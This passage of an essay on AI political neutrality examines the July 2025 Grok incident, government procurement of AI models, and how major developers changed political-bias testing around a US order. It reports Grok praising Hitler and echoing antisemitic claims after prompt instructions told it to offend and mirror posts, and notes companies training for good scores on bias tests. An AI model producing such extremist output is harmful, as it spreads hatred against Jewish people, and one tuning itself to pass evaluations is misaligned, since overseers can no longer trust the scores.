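Around 6 July, xAI added a sentence to Grok's published prompt telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, suggested that people with Jewish surnames were behind anti-white activism, and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, removed the sentence and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text.

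On 12 July xAI apologised and gave a different explanation. It said an update to the code around the model had been active for about 16 hours and had brought back old instructions. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human in an engaging way. xAI removed instructions one at a time to find the cause, and concluded that these lines had led Grok to copy extremist posts in the same thread. The company said the underlying model had not caused the problem.

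None of the instructions mentioned Jews or Hitler, but a few general remarks about tone were apparently enough to change what Grok said about race and religion without retraining. The incident also shows a weakness in relying on disclosed prompts. Neumann and colleagues point out that governing a model through its prompt assumes both that the text reveals what the system is meant to do and that the system will do it. Critics who read Grok's published prompt blamed the sentence about politically incorrect claims, while xAI blamed other lines. If xAI was right, the critics had misidentified the cause. Grok's posts also lacked the good evidence that the published sentence required.

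But xAI had an interest in blaming old code instead of its model, and outsiders could not repeat its tests. Users were also goading Grok, and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, had announced a major update to it on 4 July, so the instructions may not have been the whole cause.

The incident is poor evidence about neutrality rules. xAI's instructions encouraged Grok to offend people and imitate them, whereas a mandate discourages taking sides. Grok's failure was recklessness, while the main worry about mandates is that they will make models too cautious. Still, an agency can fairly conclude that it should test even small changes to political instructions before releasing them to the public.

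### One model or two

Civilian agencies mostly get the same models as everyone else. In January 2025 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Gov, which let agencies run GPT-4o, then its standard commercial model, in their own Microsoft cloud. That August, GSA arranged for agencies to get ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to companies, for $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic offered Claude at the same price. In September GSA approved Meta's Llama models, which anyone could download. Britain's GOV.UK Chat also uses a commercial model, Claude, with official instructions and filters added.

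Separate models exist for national security. Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025 and said it refuses less often when handling classified material. OpenAI and xAI have also offered custom models for national security work. A supplier can therefore change how often a model refuses for one government customer without changing it for the public. But OMB's memorandum exempts national security systems, so the separate models are mostly in areas where the neutrality rules don't apply.

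A supplier that wants to satisfy a civilian agency can write a special system prompt, fine-tune a separate copy, or change the model it sells to everyone. The prompt is cheapest, and the federal order's disclosure option makes it more attractive. A separate copy is affordable too, since fine-tuning costs far less than building a model, but the supplier would have to test and update it alongside the main one.

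A company whose public chatbot looks partisan will still face political attacks, even if its government edition is neutral. Changing the common model can help avoid those attacks, so the more a supplier worries about its general reputation with an administration, the more likely it is to change the model for everyone. A school in Ohio or a ministry in Berlin would then get a model shaped partly by what the US government considers neutral.

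### What the companies changed, and why

Stray and colleagues write that AI companies reacted to the July 2025 order by tuning their models against neutrality tests. The companies have published more about political bias since then, but all four developers below had started work on it, or announced plans to, before the order.

| Company | Before the order | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | February 2025: rules for its models tell them to have no agenda and to take an objective point of view by default | October 2025: publishes its test for political bias, with results |
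| Anthropic | 2024: begins character training with Claude 3 | November 2025: publishes its paired-prompt test; 2026: puts balance on controversial topics into Claude's constitution |
| Meta | April 2025: says that leading models have leaned left, and that Llama 4 refuses fewer questions on debated topics | August 2025: takes on a conservative activist as an adviser on bias |
| xAI | June 2025: Musk says that xAI will retrain Grok on a corrected body of knowledge | July 2025: revises Grok's prompts again; August 2025: reports a political bias score for Grok 4 |

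Procurement is a weak explanation for Meta's decision to make Robby Starbuck an adviser. Starbuck had sued the company because its chatbot falsely linked him to the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, and the advisory role was part of the settlement. Meta also had little to gain from federal sales, since agencies could download its model for free.

Elon Musk's opinions explain the changes in Grok's answers better than President Trump's order does, because the changes came before Trump signed it. In July 2025, when a user asked about the biggest threat to Western civilisation, Grok's answer was misinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and the next day the answer was low birth rates. *The New York Times* found that by 11 July, Grok's answers to more than half of a set of political questions had moved to the right since May, while about a third had moved left,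 mostly on social issues (*How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image*, 2025).

The order is more likely to have influenced Anthropic and OpenAI, at least in what they published and when. Anthropic's announcement did not mention the order, but it came a few weeks after David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, had publicly attacked the company and its chief executive had defended Claude against the charge of political bias. That suggests pressure from the administration, which is not quite the same as a purchasing rule. A company might publish such a test to calm a hostile official even if it sold nothing to the government. OpenAI's test extends principles it had announced five months before the order, and a company with hundreds of millions of users has to satisfy many people on both political sides.

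OMB's memorandum now lets agencies ask suppliers for the results of bias evaluations, a use these tests did not have at first. Even if a company didn't create its test because of the order, the order gives it a reason to keep running the test and to train for a good score.

A comparison with developers that don't sell to the US government would help to separate procurement from other causes. If S is a supplier's average score for evasiveness and N is the average for the other developers, a rough estimate of the order's effect is

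(S_after − S_before) − (N_after − N_before).

Users and critics press every developer to some extent, so subtracting the second change removes much of their influence. Developers copy one another, which would make the estimate too small, and a company might change its model in the hope of winning a contract. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. It would require old models that researchers can still run, and companies often withdraw models within a couple of years.

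Whatever their motives, OpenAI and Anthropic tested the models they sell to the general public, and Anthropic's published instructions on political topics apply to its ordinary Claude apps. People who use these products but never visit a government website therefore already get answers shaped by these policies.
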